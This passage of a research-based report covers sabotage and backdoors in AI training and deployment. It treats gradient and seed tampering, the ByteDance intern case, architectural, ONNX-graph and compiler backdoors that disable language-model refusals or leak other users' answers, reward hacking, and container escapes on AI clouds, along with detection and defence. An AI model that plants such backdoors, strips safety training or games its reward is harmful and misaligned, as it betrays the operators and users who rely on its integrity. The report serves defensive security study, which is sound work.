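They also planted backdoors using only genuine, correctly labelled photos. Examples affect the weights only through their gradients, and different photos can produce nearly the same gradient. The attacker works out what gradient a batch of mislabelled photos with the trigger would give, then searches for a batch of ordinary photos that comes close. The best results came from a trigger spread across the whole photo. It worked on 91% of test photos when the attacker could see the model and 68% otherwise, compared with 99% for openly poisoned data. A trigger made of white lines worked on at most 34% with access to the model and 18% without, where guessing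 would give about 10%. Altering the loss is much more reliable. The clean-photo backdoor also uses some photos more often than others, so counting how often each is used would reveal it, whereas sorting leaves the counts unchanged.

### Learning rates, gradients and seeds

An intruder who only wants to ruin a model can simply change the learning rate. In the one-weight example, each step multiplies the difference between w and x by 1 minus the learning rate. A rate of 0.5 halves the difference, while a rate of 2.5 makes it half as large again and moves w to the other side of x at every step. Engineers would notice that quickly and check the configuration. A learning rate that is several times too low is harder to spot, because the loss still falls.

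Configuration files record the settings engineers asked for, which may differ from what the program did. Under the simple update rule, code that doubles every gradient has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, but the file still shows the original number. Many large models instead use Adam, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so constant doubling would largely cancel out but occasional doubling would not. Reversing a gradient moves the weights in the direction that increases the error. If this happens on one processor out of hundreds, its copy of the model drifts from the others, and its contributions to the shared average get steadily worse.

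A random seed is the number from which a program computes its "random" choices, including how it shuffles the training data. The same seed gives the same choices, which lets engineers replay a failed run. If someone replaces the fixed seed with the current time, no replay will match the original run.

In a job on many machines, the seed also determines how the data is divided. Every machine computes the same shuffle and takes a different slice of it. If each machine makes its own shuffle, the slices overlap and some examples are missed. With 100 machines, a given example has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of going unused in a given pass. The next pass misses a different 37%, so accuracy may suffer only slightly, but the engineers can no longer reproduce a fault.

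An attacker who can choose the seed but not change the code is much weaker. They could try many seeds and keep the one that gives the worst data order, but a shuffle almost never produces an order as extreme as a sorted one. Shumailov and colleagues compare training to cryptography, which also depends on good random numbers, and argue that developers should be able to show where their random numbers came from.

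### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, code called the reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For example, developers use this to teach language models to program, with software tests as the scorer.

An attacker could change the score to

R = R_task + b·R_hidden,

where R_hidden is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and the answer does what the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. This resembles the altered loss, but the attacker has less control. The altered loss supplies the wrong answer directly, whereas a reward can strengthen only what the model already produces. If the model would approve a bad claim once in 10,000 attempts, it would need about 10,000 attempts at prompts with the trigger before it earned the first bonus. An attacker would do better to reward something the model already does fairly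 often.

Even when nobody has tampered with the reward function, models regularly find ways to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else useful. Engineers who saw strange behaviour would probably suspect an accidental flaw in the function before they suspected a colleague of altering it. The graph of rewards would not help them tell the difference, because the altered function produces its numbers. They could keep a sample of the model's answers and score it again with a clean copy of the function, stored where the job cannot change it.

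### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged training on more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. Its statement, quoted by Futurism, said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. According to the South China Morning Post, the company denied that the interference affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, and said some reports were inaccurate.

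ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reports. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his intern wages, but rejected the larger damages claim and the request for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

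In a podcast that month, Tian admitted using a program written by ChatGPT to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said he did this because the other intern had been taking people's computing time and stopping their programs. He denies touching anyone else's experiments.

Within 13 hours, former colleagues published a far more serious account, which five of them signed, according to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). ByteDance's internal notice of November 2024 had dated the sabotage to June and July of that year and blamed a dispute over resources. The colleagues say it began in March and affected two projects. The first was LlamaGen, an image generator that depended on a language model. Tian allegedly mixed noise into that model's weights, then rescaled them so that their overall size looked normal. The second was Goku, a larger video project. The colleagues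 say he altered the copy of PyTorch on its training machines so that it took random seeds from the clock, doubled gradients while logging normal values, and occasionally kept one process from synchronising with the rest.

Tian's admission and the judgment establish that he interfered with training. The allegations of a longer period and more sophisticated methods rest on documents from people who say he harmed their work. ifeng checked some of the named witnesses and found that they had worked at ByteDance, which supports their identities more than their technical claims. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had answered the new allegations when ifeng published them. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous report from December 2024, had made several of the same accusations, but it may come from the same people.

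In a separate case, a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. Wang also had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what the court awarded ByteDance.

### Telling sabotage from error

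Large training jobs often break down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, according to a figure Huxiu cites. That is about one every three hours. At the same rate per processor, a job on 800 processors would stop about once every two and a half days. Goku ran on about 100 machines with several hundred processors, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The colleagues say its jobs stopped every one to three days at first, which would have looked normal, but later lasted only two or three hours. That is roughly 25 times the expected rate, though a faulty network switch or a bad software update could also explain it.

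Rare faults also often escape the usual test, in which engineers take a suspect machine out of the cluster and run it alone. The colleagues say the altered code made a process skip synchronisation with a probability between about one in 260,000 and one in 2 million. If the probability was one in a million, a job with 800 processors synchronising once per step would stall about every 1,250 steps, while one processor on its own would run for about a million steps before showing the fault. Huxiu reports that the isolated machines passed their tests. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause. The colleagues say Tian attended their meetings and adjusted his code to avoid whatever they planned to check next.

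On 30 July 2024, a team member looked inside the container on one machine and found that someone had altered PyTorch's code for sampling data. According to the login records, the only person besides the machine's owner who had logged in was Tian, who said he had done so to study the code. The next day, the team reportedly found the sabotage scripts in his personal folder. The team's version control had missed the change because it did not cover files inside containers, according to the anonymous report. The scripts also allegedly reset the date on each file they altered, so the file dates did not reveal the change either.

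A fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, would have revealed the change regardless of the file's date. Several other records can help distinguish tampering from accidental faults.

| Record | Points to a fault or honest bug | Points to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of installed code | They match the official release or an approved change | They differ and nobody can explain why |
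| Hardware errors and the machines each job used | Failures stay with one machine or cable | Failures follow one project to new machines |
| The seed and the examples in each batch | The seed reproduces the recorded order | The seed gives a different order |
| Weights on each processor after a step | Copies differ only where the hardware reports errors | Copies differ on healthy hardware |
| Logged gradients and actual changes in the weights | They agree | They disagree |
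| Logins | Only the job's owners and administrators appear | Someone else appears shortly before failures begin |

None of these signs is proof by itself. Engineers patch libraries in a hurry and forget to record it, processors sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, and an intruder may use a colleague's account. Unexplained code together with an unexplained login is much stronger evidence than either alone. The records must be stored where the job cannot write to them, and a program outside the job should compute the important numbers. At ByteDance, if the colleagues are right, the function that doubled the gradients also supplied the normal-looking values in the log.

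The most direct check is to repeat a few steps from a saved checkpoint on a clean machine and compare the weights. Small differences are normal, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order, so a very mild attack could go unnoticed. The check works well against frequent tampering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a version of their attack that needs less computation because it alters only 10% of batches, and repeating 44 randomly chosen steps would have a 99% chance of including at least one altered batch. The check would almost certainly miss tampering that occurs once in a million steps.

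## Backdoors built into model architecture

Engineers who suspect tampering can retrain a model from scratch, using clean data on a clean machine. This removes any backdoor in the weights but may not remove one in the architecture, because engineers usually keep the same model definition, including the attacker's changes. An attacker can plant an architectural backdoor without the victim's data or processors, just by changing the model definition, the exported model or the tool that compiles it.

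### Why retraining can leave the backdoor in place

Let f(x) be a model's normal output for an input x. An attacker can add a second term to the definition:

output = f(x) + t(x)·v.

Here t detects the trigger; its value is near zero on ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present. The fixed vector v sets how much to add to each part of the output. All the trainable weights are in f, so training cannot adjust t or v.

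Suppose the insurer's claims model produces one score for "reject" and one for "approve". It converts them to probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of (2.0, 0.5) give "reject" a probability of 82%. If the trigger adds 10 to the "approve" score, the scores become (2.0, 10.5) and "approve" gets more than 99.9%. If the insurer retrains from scratch and the new model favors "reject" more strongly for the same claim, with scores of (5, −1), the trigger changes them to (5, 9) and "approve" still gets 98%.

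Clean training does not weaken this backdoor, because when t(x) is zero, the output, the loss and every gradient are the same as they would be without the extra term. A backdoor stored in the weights is more vulnerable, since fine-tuning changes those weights and a full reset erases them.

The argument depends on the detector staying at zero throughout training. If the detector sometimes fires on ordinary examples, it raises the loss, and training can adjust f to cancel the detector's effect. Engineers who knew the trigger could deliberately cause the same adjustment by training on examples that contain it, paired with the correct answers.

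### Experiments on image classifiers

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). Its trigger was a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the corner of a picture. An image classifier passes the picture through many layers of weights, after which an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't recognise a checkerboard. The researchers therefore added a connection that carried the original picture past those layers to a later step, where fixed operations measured how much white and how much black each small area contained and multiplied the two amounts. The product was large only where both colours appeared close together, and adding it to the model's internal values overwhelmed them.

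The hardest test compared three backdoors in the same type of classifier, one from poisoned data, one from weights edited by hand and one from the architecture. Each worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the models on a new task, recognising the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the first two backdoors, but the architectural one still cut accuracy to about an eighth, no better than guessing. In the published examples, the model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

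Fine-tuning a model trained on German traffic signs to recognize Belgian ones gave a similar result. The hand-edited backdoor vanished after one pass through the data and the poisoned one faded gradually, but the architectural one remained.

This first design had clear weaknesses. The attacker could make the model fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. The backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos was 80.2%, compared with 81.4% for a normal model. The extra connection was also easy to spot. Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed rejecting any architecture in which the input can reach the output without passing through trainable layers. They also suggested using software to look for components whose output always stays within fixed limits.

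*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these weaknesses. Its backdoors use logic gates built from ordinary operations such as addition, with no trainable weights. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Combinations of NAND gates can compute any yes-or-no function, so an attacker can detect any chosen pattern and choose the model's output when it appears.

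The researchers sorted architectural backdoors into 12 types by how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the model, and whether the attacker chooses the resulting answer. In tests on CIFAR-10, all 12 types worked every time without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Models trained from the same random seed ended up with identical weights with or without the backdoor. Eleven types made the model 3.5% to 8% slower, and the twelfth made it more than 100 times slower. Ten types needed only 6 to 22 extra lines of code.

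Langford and colleagues also describe a version that survives training on examples that contain the trigger:

output = f(x)·(1 − d(x)),

where d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With the trigger, the output is zero whatever the weights are. The gradients are zero too, so the model learns nothing from those examples.

A ban on suspicious combinations of operations would be hard to enforce, because the researchers found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate from four operations. They recommend tracing the raw input as far as the first trainable layer, since a trigger detector that doesn't depend on the weights must read data whose meaning the attacker can predict. A typical model has such data in only a few places, mainly the input, the output and any frozen layers.

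They also tested a "sandbox", which puts small trainable layers before and after the suspect model. These layers distort the trigger before it reaches the detector, and in tests they disrupted the backdoors with a small loss of accuracy. The method suits images because small changes to pixels rarely change what a picture shows. It would be harder to apply to a language model, whose input is a list of whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words.

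### Steering models that handle text and images

Each layer of a language model passes on lists of numbers that represent what the model has read so far. Adding the right vector to these numbers can push the model towards a behaviour, such as refusing to answer. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built this into the architecture of models that handle text and images. Their t(x) is 1 if a chosen word or character appears in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and they add v at an intermediate layer instead of at the final output.

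To find v, they gave the model two sets of prompts, one that produced the desired behaviour and one that did not. They averaged the model's internal numbers for each set and subtracted one average from the other. For refusal, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion weights, refused every harmless question in the tests, and the slightly smaller LLaVA-1.5 refused about 99% of them. With a different vector, both models described every harmful image as harmless. When the trigger was absent, both models were as accurate as before. In image generators given ordinary captions, the trigger raised the share of pictures that contained nudity from 0.8% to 90.5% in FLUX, but only from 0.3% to 19.3% in the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. In these tests the trigger was a Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin one.

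Briglia and colleagues argue that the detector would survive fine-tuning because it has no trainable weights, but they did not test this. The vector is more fragile than the detector, since the attacker computes it for one set of weights. A direction that means "refuse" in one model has no fixed meaning in another trained from scratch. After full retraining, the trigger would probably still disrupt the model but might no longer produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

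### Reading and changing other users' answers

In all these experiments, the trigger affects only the answer to the input that contains it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents architectures in which one user's prompt can expose or change another user's answer. An attacker can therefore reach many customers directly through one altered model. Containers and virtual machines cannot block this attack, because all the requests are legitimately inside the same program.

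The attack exploits batching. Loading a model's weights into a processor's working units takes time, so servers often run the model on several users' requests at once. The data form a table with one row per request. In a correctly designed model, each row of the output depends only on the matching row of the input, and the server sends each user their own row. The attacker adds operations to the model that copy or combine rows.

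The people in a batch may be the insurer's own policyholders. If a managed platform serves one copy of a popular model to many companies, the batch may also include customers of different firms.

To use the backdoor, the attacker sends an ordinary request that starts with the trigger. The detector looks for it in the record of the prompt that the first layer keeps while the model writes its answer, so the backdoor stays active from the first word to the last. Küchler and colleagues describe three attacks:

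- **Get** copies another user's answer into the attacker's row. The other user still receives the normal answer and notices nothing.
- **Set** replaces another user's answer with the attacker's.
- **Steer** pushes another user's answer in a chosen direction, for example towards refusal.

Get and Set copy data directly, so they work whenever the trigger activates them, and the researchers saw no need to measure how often they succeed. Neither reveals the other user's question, although an attacker can often infer it from the answer. Steering can make the model repeat the question before answering it, so an attacker who also copied that answer would have both the question and the answer.

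The researchers tested steering on three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. When they changed the most suitable layer, the models repeated the user's text in 88%, 100% and 99% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. Steering could also make all three refuse requests or threaten to report the user to a security team at least 99% of the time. It worked badly at some layers, with success as low as 3%, but an attacker can try them all before releasing the model.

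Get and Set together added 19 operations to a model that had more than 4,000. The 5.7-gigabyte file grew by 8 kilobytes.

The attacker cannot choose who else is in the batch, which makes it hard to spy on a particular person. The published example of Get also assumes that the attacker's request is in the first row and the victim's in the second. If a server placed 32 requests at random, the attacker's would come first about 3% of the time, so the attacker would have to send many requests or build a more elaborate detector. But 10,000 requests would yield about 300 answers meant for strangers, which could be useful for fraud or phishing.

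Data can cross between rows without an attacker. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to one of several specialised parts. In some designs, each part can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so one user's text can displace another's and slightly change the answer. Researchers had already used this effect to extract prompts, though inefficiently.

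### Proving that users' data stay apart

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a model for such leaks before deployment. It traces which users' data could influence each value in the computational graph, the network of operations that makes up the architecture.

The program gives each user in the batch a number. It then labels every value in the graph with the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data might have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lower minimum and the higher maximum, so combining (3, 3) with (5, 5) gives (3, 5). If a label contains two different numbers, data from at least two users may have mixed. Weights have a neutral label, so combining a weight with another value leaves that value's label unchanged.

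Later operations can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but can never narrow the gap between them, so a leak cannot disappear from the labels before the output. If every value in each user's output has only that user's label, such as (3, 3) for user 3, the program has proved that the graph keeps the users' data separate. The program needs to store only two numbers for each value instead of a full list of users.

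The program doesn't need to be given the trigger, because it counts every path by which one user's data could reach another's output, even if the path is inactive on ordinary inputs. It therefore detects Get, Set and Steer by design.

Küchler and colleagues ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks and found leaks in 269, all apparently accidental. The leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers by rounding them to a small set of levels. The operation chose the levels from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data could slightly change how the model rounded another's. The researchers think this would be difficult to exploit.

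The check gave neither result for the other 1,050 files. It requires fixed input sizes, a known batch layout and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many published models do not meet these conditions. Even the largest models it could analyse took less than 30 minutes each, a short wait for a company about to deploy one.

A proof covers only one set of input sizes. An attacker could hide a leak that appears only at another size, so operators have to check every version they run. The proof also depends on the compiler and server working correctly, and it doesn't cover indirect clues such as how long an answer takes. The check detects only data mixing between users, so a backdoor that approves the attacker's own fraudulent claim would pass because it uses no one else's data.

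### Changes to exported graphs

Developers usually write and train a model in a flexible program such as PyTorch, then export it to a format designed for fast use. One common format, ONNX, stores the computational graph and the weights in a file that many different programs can run. An attacker who can edit the file can add operations without retraining the model or changing the code that defined it.

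The security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated this in October 2024 under the name ShadowLogic. It altered an image classifier so that red pixels made it label any photo as a tench, a kind of fish. It also altered a system that detects objects in video so that it stopped reporting people whenever a cup was in view. An attacker could trigger this backdoor by showing a cup to a security camera, without altering the image file. A third demonstration made Phi-3, a small language model, produce a fixed sentence in response to a secret phrase.

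In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the method to switch off the safety training of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. They compared the models' internal values on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to find a vector that suppresses refusals, then edited the graph to apply it when the trigger appeared. Neither model complied with any of the harmful test requests without the backdoor, but with it Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama 3.2 with 70%. The backdoor slowed the models by only 1.2%.

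In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested whether such changes survive fine-tuning. They used a small classifier that decides whether a picture contains a person, and compared a backdoor in the graph with one trained into the weights. The figures show how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

| Backdoor | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
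| In the graph | 100% | 100% |
| In the weights | 74% | 36% |

A model without a backdoor also gave the attacker's answer 36% of the time, so fine-tuning had in effect removed the backdoor in the weights. The backdoor in the graph also survived conversion to ONNX and to Nvidia's TensorRT format. HiddenLayer, which published this test, sells a scanner for these backdoors. It did not test fine-tuning on the language models, although Schulz and colleagues expect the same result.

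A backdoor's ability to survive retraining matters less in an exported graph than in a model definition. If the insurer retrains from its original code and exports a new file, that file replaces the edited graph. But an attacker who controls the export program can add the backdoor to every new file.

### Changes made by a compiler

A compiler turns a model's computational graph into instructions for a particular processor. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered a widely used compiler so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. The original code, training data, weights and architecture were all clean, so inspecting them would not have revealed the backdoor.

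The researchers tested ImpNet on image and text classifiers. It worked every time the trigger was present and did not affect other inputs. One text trigger was the spacing between uses of the word "and". A writer could work the pattern into a natural passage, and a filter for harmful content would then let it through. Someone who knew the general method but not the exact pattern would have to search about 4 million possibilities. The pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so a test on ordinary text would almost certainly miss it. The image trigger had vastly more possibilities.

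To use this attack, someone has to get a malicious compiler or a compiled model to the victim, or persuade a compiler's developers to accept harmful code. This is harder than publishing a model, but a compromised compiler could affect every model it compiles, including models from developers who check their own work carefully.

An attacker can sometimes use an uncompromised conversion tool. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that are inactive at full precision and become active after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. The attacker sets the weights so that ordinary rounding activates the backdoor. This backdoor is in the weights, not the architecture, but tests of the full-precision model still miss it.

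### Whether anyone has used them

All the evidence that architectural backdoors survive retraining comes from image classifiers. The experiments on language models show that such backdoors work in the model as the attacker released it.

| Work | Where the change is | Models tested | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Model definition | Image classifiers | Survived fine-tuning and training from scratch |
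| Langford and colleagues | Model definition | Image classifiers | Survived training from scratch |
| Ring and Divyanshu | Model definition, then exported graph | Small image classifier | Survived fine-tuning |
| Briglia and colleagues | Model definition | Vision-language models and image generators | Not tested |
| Küchler and colleagues | Exported graph | Language models, one of which also reads images | Not tested |
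| Schulz and colleagues | Exported graph | Language models | Not tested |
| Clifford and colleagues | Compiler | Image and text classifiers | Does not apply, because the compiler acts after training |

This work reports no confirmed attack that used an architectural backdoor. The closest cases come from automated scanners. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that the security company Protect AI flagged public models on Hugging Face, including SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing such backdoors, but that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the suspicious parts. Protect AI's scanner had raised about 352,000 warnings by then, but these covered many kinds of problem.

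Other companies have also automated the search. JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* describes a category of warning for hidden layers and conditional paths in ONNX files. An unusual branch does not prove an attack, since many benign models have complicated graphs.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a good backdoor stays inactive until someone uses the trigger. Still, attackers can steal passwords or computing power much more easily and profit from them immediately. An architectural backdoor is mainly useful to someone who wants to control a particular model's decisions and can wait.

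### Whether code review would catch the change

Langford and colleagues tested whether 11 students and researchers at one university would notice strange operations in a model definition. They first showed the participants pairs of models and asked which they would rather use, without mentioning backdoors. When one model in the pair had a backdoor, participants chose it in 12 of 36 cases. They cared mostly about simplicity, coding style and whether they knew the model.

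The researchers then warned participants about backdoors and gave them two minutes to inspect each model. The paper reports that participants found the backdoor 37% of the time, which matches 11 of the 30 reviews of backdoored models. The text also gives a figure of 10 out of 55, but the 55 include 25 reviews of clean models, in 10 of which participants suspected something harmless. Success varied with the design, from four out of five reviews for one model to one out of eight for another.

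Briglia and colleagues gave 14 people more time and only four files to read. Most were doctoral students, and three worked in industry. During the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and in each pair, more than half preferred the version with the backdoor. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors, but nobody found the other.

Both studies are small, and neither resembles a careful review at a large company, where reviewers usually see which lines were changed, by whom and why. Twenty unexplained lines are much easier to question in a list of changes than in a file of several hundred lines. Küchler and colleagues accept that code review at leading AI laboratories may deter a rogue employee, but they think the greater danger comes from third parties who convert or fine-tune models and publish the results.

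If the insurer used a well-known architecture, it could make a similar comparison by checking the downloaded definition against the official one. It could also avoid running the downloaded definition by using a serving program such as vLLM, which includes its own definitions of many popular language models and can load just the weights from a download. Neither precaution helps with a new architecture whose only definition comes from the attacker.

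Reviewers of the source code will not see changes in an exported graph. Schulz and colleagues propose computing a fingerprint of each graph and comparing it with a public list of trusted versions. This would reveal any edit, including those that legitimate tools make to speed up the graph. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of one such tool on more than 500 models, in which it changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classifiers. A company would need either a trusted fingerprint for the exact version it runs or someone to explain each difference.

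AI models may be better than people at finding architectural backdoors. In January 2024 Langford and colleagues gave six altered architectures to two free chatbots, Google's Bard and ChatGPT. Bard found many of the backdoors and generally did better than the human participants, though it also flagged harmless code. ChatGPT found none. Current models are far better at reading code and would probably find more, but an attacker can use the same models to test a backdoor before releasing it.

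Briglia and colleagues tested a detector that monitors the model while it runs. It measures how much the internal values change from one layer to the next and reports unusual jumps. In one test it caught all 500 prompts that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. In another it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged about 10%. At the lower rate, a service with a million requests a day would get 26,000 false alarms a day. The detector can also identify the word that caused an alarm, which would help engineers find the trigger. But it detects the backdoor only when someone uses it, and an attacker might evade it by spreading the change over several layers.

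## Keeping customers apart on shared machines and networks

An attacker who has taken over one job must still cross an isolation boundary to reach another customer. Platforms build that boundary in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What tenants still share | What one flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on one server | The operating system's core, drivers, server and network | Every job on the server |
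| Containers, each inside its own virtual machine | The hypervisor, server, network and platform's orchestrator | A container flaw exposes only the tenant's own virtual machine, but a hypervisor flaw can expose the others |
| Virtual machines that tenants run themselves | The hypervisor, server and network | Every virtual machine on the server |
| Whole machines | The network, storage and management systems, and the same hardware at different times | Anything a badly configured network reaches, or the machine's next tenant |
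| Dedicated clusters | The provider's staff, tools and suppliers | One customer's whole cluster |

A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, handles relatively few kinds of request from them. Containers send hundreds of kinds to the operating system they share, so there are many more places for a flaw. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) advises against separating tenants on one server with containers alone, because researchers were finding new ways to escape them nearly every month.

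Renting a virtual machine outright is not always safer than running a container inside one. A malicious renter already has administrator rights in the virtual machine, so they need only a hypervisor flaw to reach other customers on the same hardware, while an attacker in a container must escape the container first. Renting outright does let the customer choose the software and depend less on the platform's orchestrator.

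Even a customer with a dedicated cluster has to trust the provider. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key held by the provider gave administrator access to every machine. The ByteDance case suggests that large customers also need boundaries between their own staff.

### NVIDIAScape, a container escape

A container uses an AI processor through a driver in the host's operating system. Many platforms set up this access with the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which runs a small helper program on the host with administrator rights when a container starts. In 2025 Wiz found that a container could take over this helper, a flaw it named NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266).

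A container image can include environment variables, named settings that programs read when they start. The helper inherited these variables even though it ran outside the container. One standard Linux variable makes a program load extra code, and because the helper used the container's files as its working folder, that code could come from the attacker's image. The helper then ran the code as the host's administrator. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that an attacker needed only three lines of instructions to build such an image, besides the malicious code itself.

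With these rights, the attacker could read or change the data and models of every other customer on the server. If the insurer's job were running there, the attacker could copy its letters, alter its checkpoints and use its service account. Making the server unreachable from the internet would not prevent this, because the attacker could rent a container on it.

Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. Nvidia published a fix on 15 July in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-23266*. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes a July 2025 CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation.

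Between April and July 2026, at least nine months after the fix, Nanos and colleagues could still exploit the flaw at several providers. They started containers from a test image that recorded whether the helper had loaded their code. The helper had loaded it, and they gained administrator rights on the host. In these cases the host was itself a virtual machine, which limited what the flaw exposed, and they did not try to break out of it. They also report escapes from virtual machines but do not explain how those worked.

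### Hugging Face and Replicate in 2024

Wiz had already crossed between customers on two AI platforms in 2024, both times by submitting a model that contained Wiz's code. At Hugging Face, the researchers uploaded a model in pickle format, and the company's hosted service ran their code when it loaded the file. This put them inside a container on a Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers, where they obtained the cloud identity of the underlying machine and used it to gain wider access to the cluster. They also found that customers of Spaces, a service for hosting small applications, could overwrite one another's container images in a shared registry. Hugging Face fixed these problems.

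Replicate runs models that customers supply as containers. A container supplied by the security company Wiz shared its network connections with another program on the platform, which communicated with a central queue of requests serving many customers. Wiz's researchers could read and change requests in the queue by inserting commands into that program's open connection. Wiz reported the flaw privately in January 2024. Replicate fixed it, then encrypted its internal traffic and restricted what model containers could do on the network. Replicate said that no customer data had been compromised.

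The researchers used an identity and a network connection that the platform had left accessible, and did not need to escape the container in either case. Wiz reports that it later demonstrated that container escapes could also give access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

### The SemiAnalysis study

Nanos and colleagues ran their tests as part of a rating of AI clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their audit software compared the versions of drivers, container tools and firmware (the permanent software inside hardware) with the oldest versions free of known flaws. They also used standard diagnostic tools to examine settings, and interviewed providers and their customers. They wrote code to demonstrate the flaws, either by hand or with AI models. They mostly used models with downloadable weights because the leading closed models often refused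 to help.

The study shows that serious faults exist on commercial platforms, but not how common they are. Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers in the worst cases or say how many of the 25 providers had each fault. The providers supplied the clusters for testing, so the results could be better or worse than they would be on an ordinary customer's cluster. The testers used no undisclosed flaws, and an attacker who had one could probably have gone further. Nanos and colleagues gave providers 90 days to respond. In every case they either checked the fix themselves or received written confirmation, so for some providers the evidence of a fix is the provider's word.

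In the most serious case, several tenants shared the machines of one Kubernetes cluster. The provider used a program called vCluster to give each tenant what looked like a separate cluster, but the testers could still see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the machines. Software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, and the rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants did not work. The program that starts containers on each machine was also reachable from the public internet.

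These faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code as that tenant. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and used it against a second account that the provider had set up for them. One real tenant on the cluster sold access to AI models through the marketplace OpenRouter. Anyone renting space on the cluster could have read the prompts of that company's users, and perhaps changed the answers they received.

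The company behind vCluster replied that the provider had ignored vCluster's documentation. The company's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) describes the software's two modes. With "shared nodes", each tenant gets its own control plane, but the tenants' containers run on the same machines. The company considers this acceptable only within one organisation. With "private nodes", each tenant also gets its own machines. For clouds that serve outside customers, the company recommends private nodes and a separate network for each tenant.

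This is a better defence than Anyscale's over Ray, because vCluster told operators not to use the product this way. But private nodes only became generally available in August 2025, so a provider that built its platform earlier could not have chosen them. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, also started with shared nodes. It later built its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team, according to vCluster. The unnamed provider fixed its cluster mainly by upgrading vCluster and following the company's advice.

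Another provider's monitoring system exposed far more tenants. The provider gave the testers a dashboard that mistakenly also showed another customer's machine. After the provider corrected the display, the testers found that the key the dashboard used could still read every tenant's logs and measurements. The system separated tenants only on the screen, not in the database. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

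The testers say they could read data including processor use, project names, folder sizes and counts of requests to AI models. They do not report reading training data or weights this way. But an attacker with the key would have learned which customers were running large jobs and when, and the names of the systems to attack.

### The training network

Tenants who rent whole machines usually still share the network that connects those machines. A cluster has a front-end network, which connects it to the internet, and a back-end network, which carries gradients between machines during training. Many back-end networks use InfiniBand, which lets one machine read or write parts of another's memory without involving the other's operating system. This traffic therefore bypasses any firewall in that operating system, so the network itself has to keep tenants apart.

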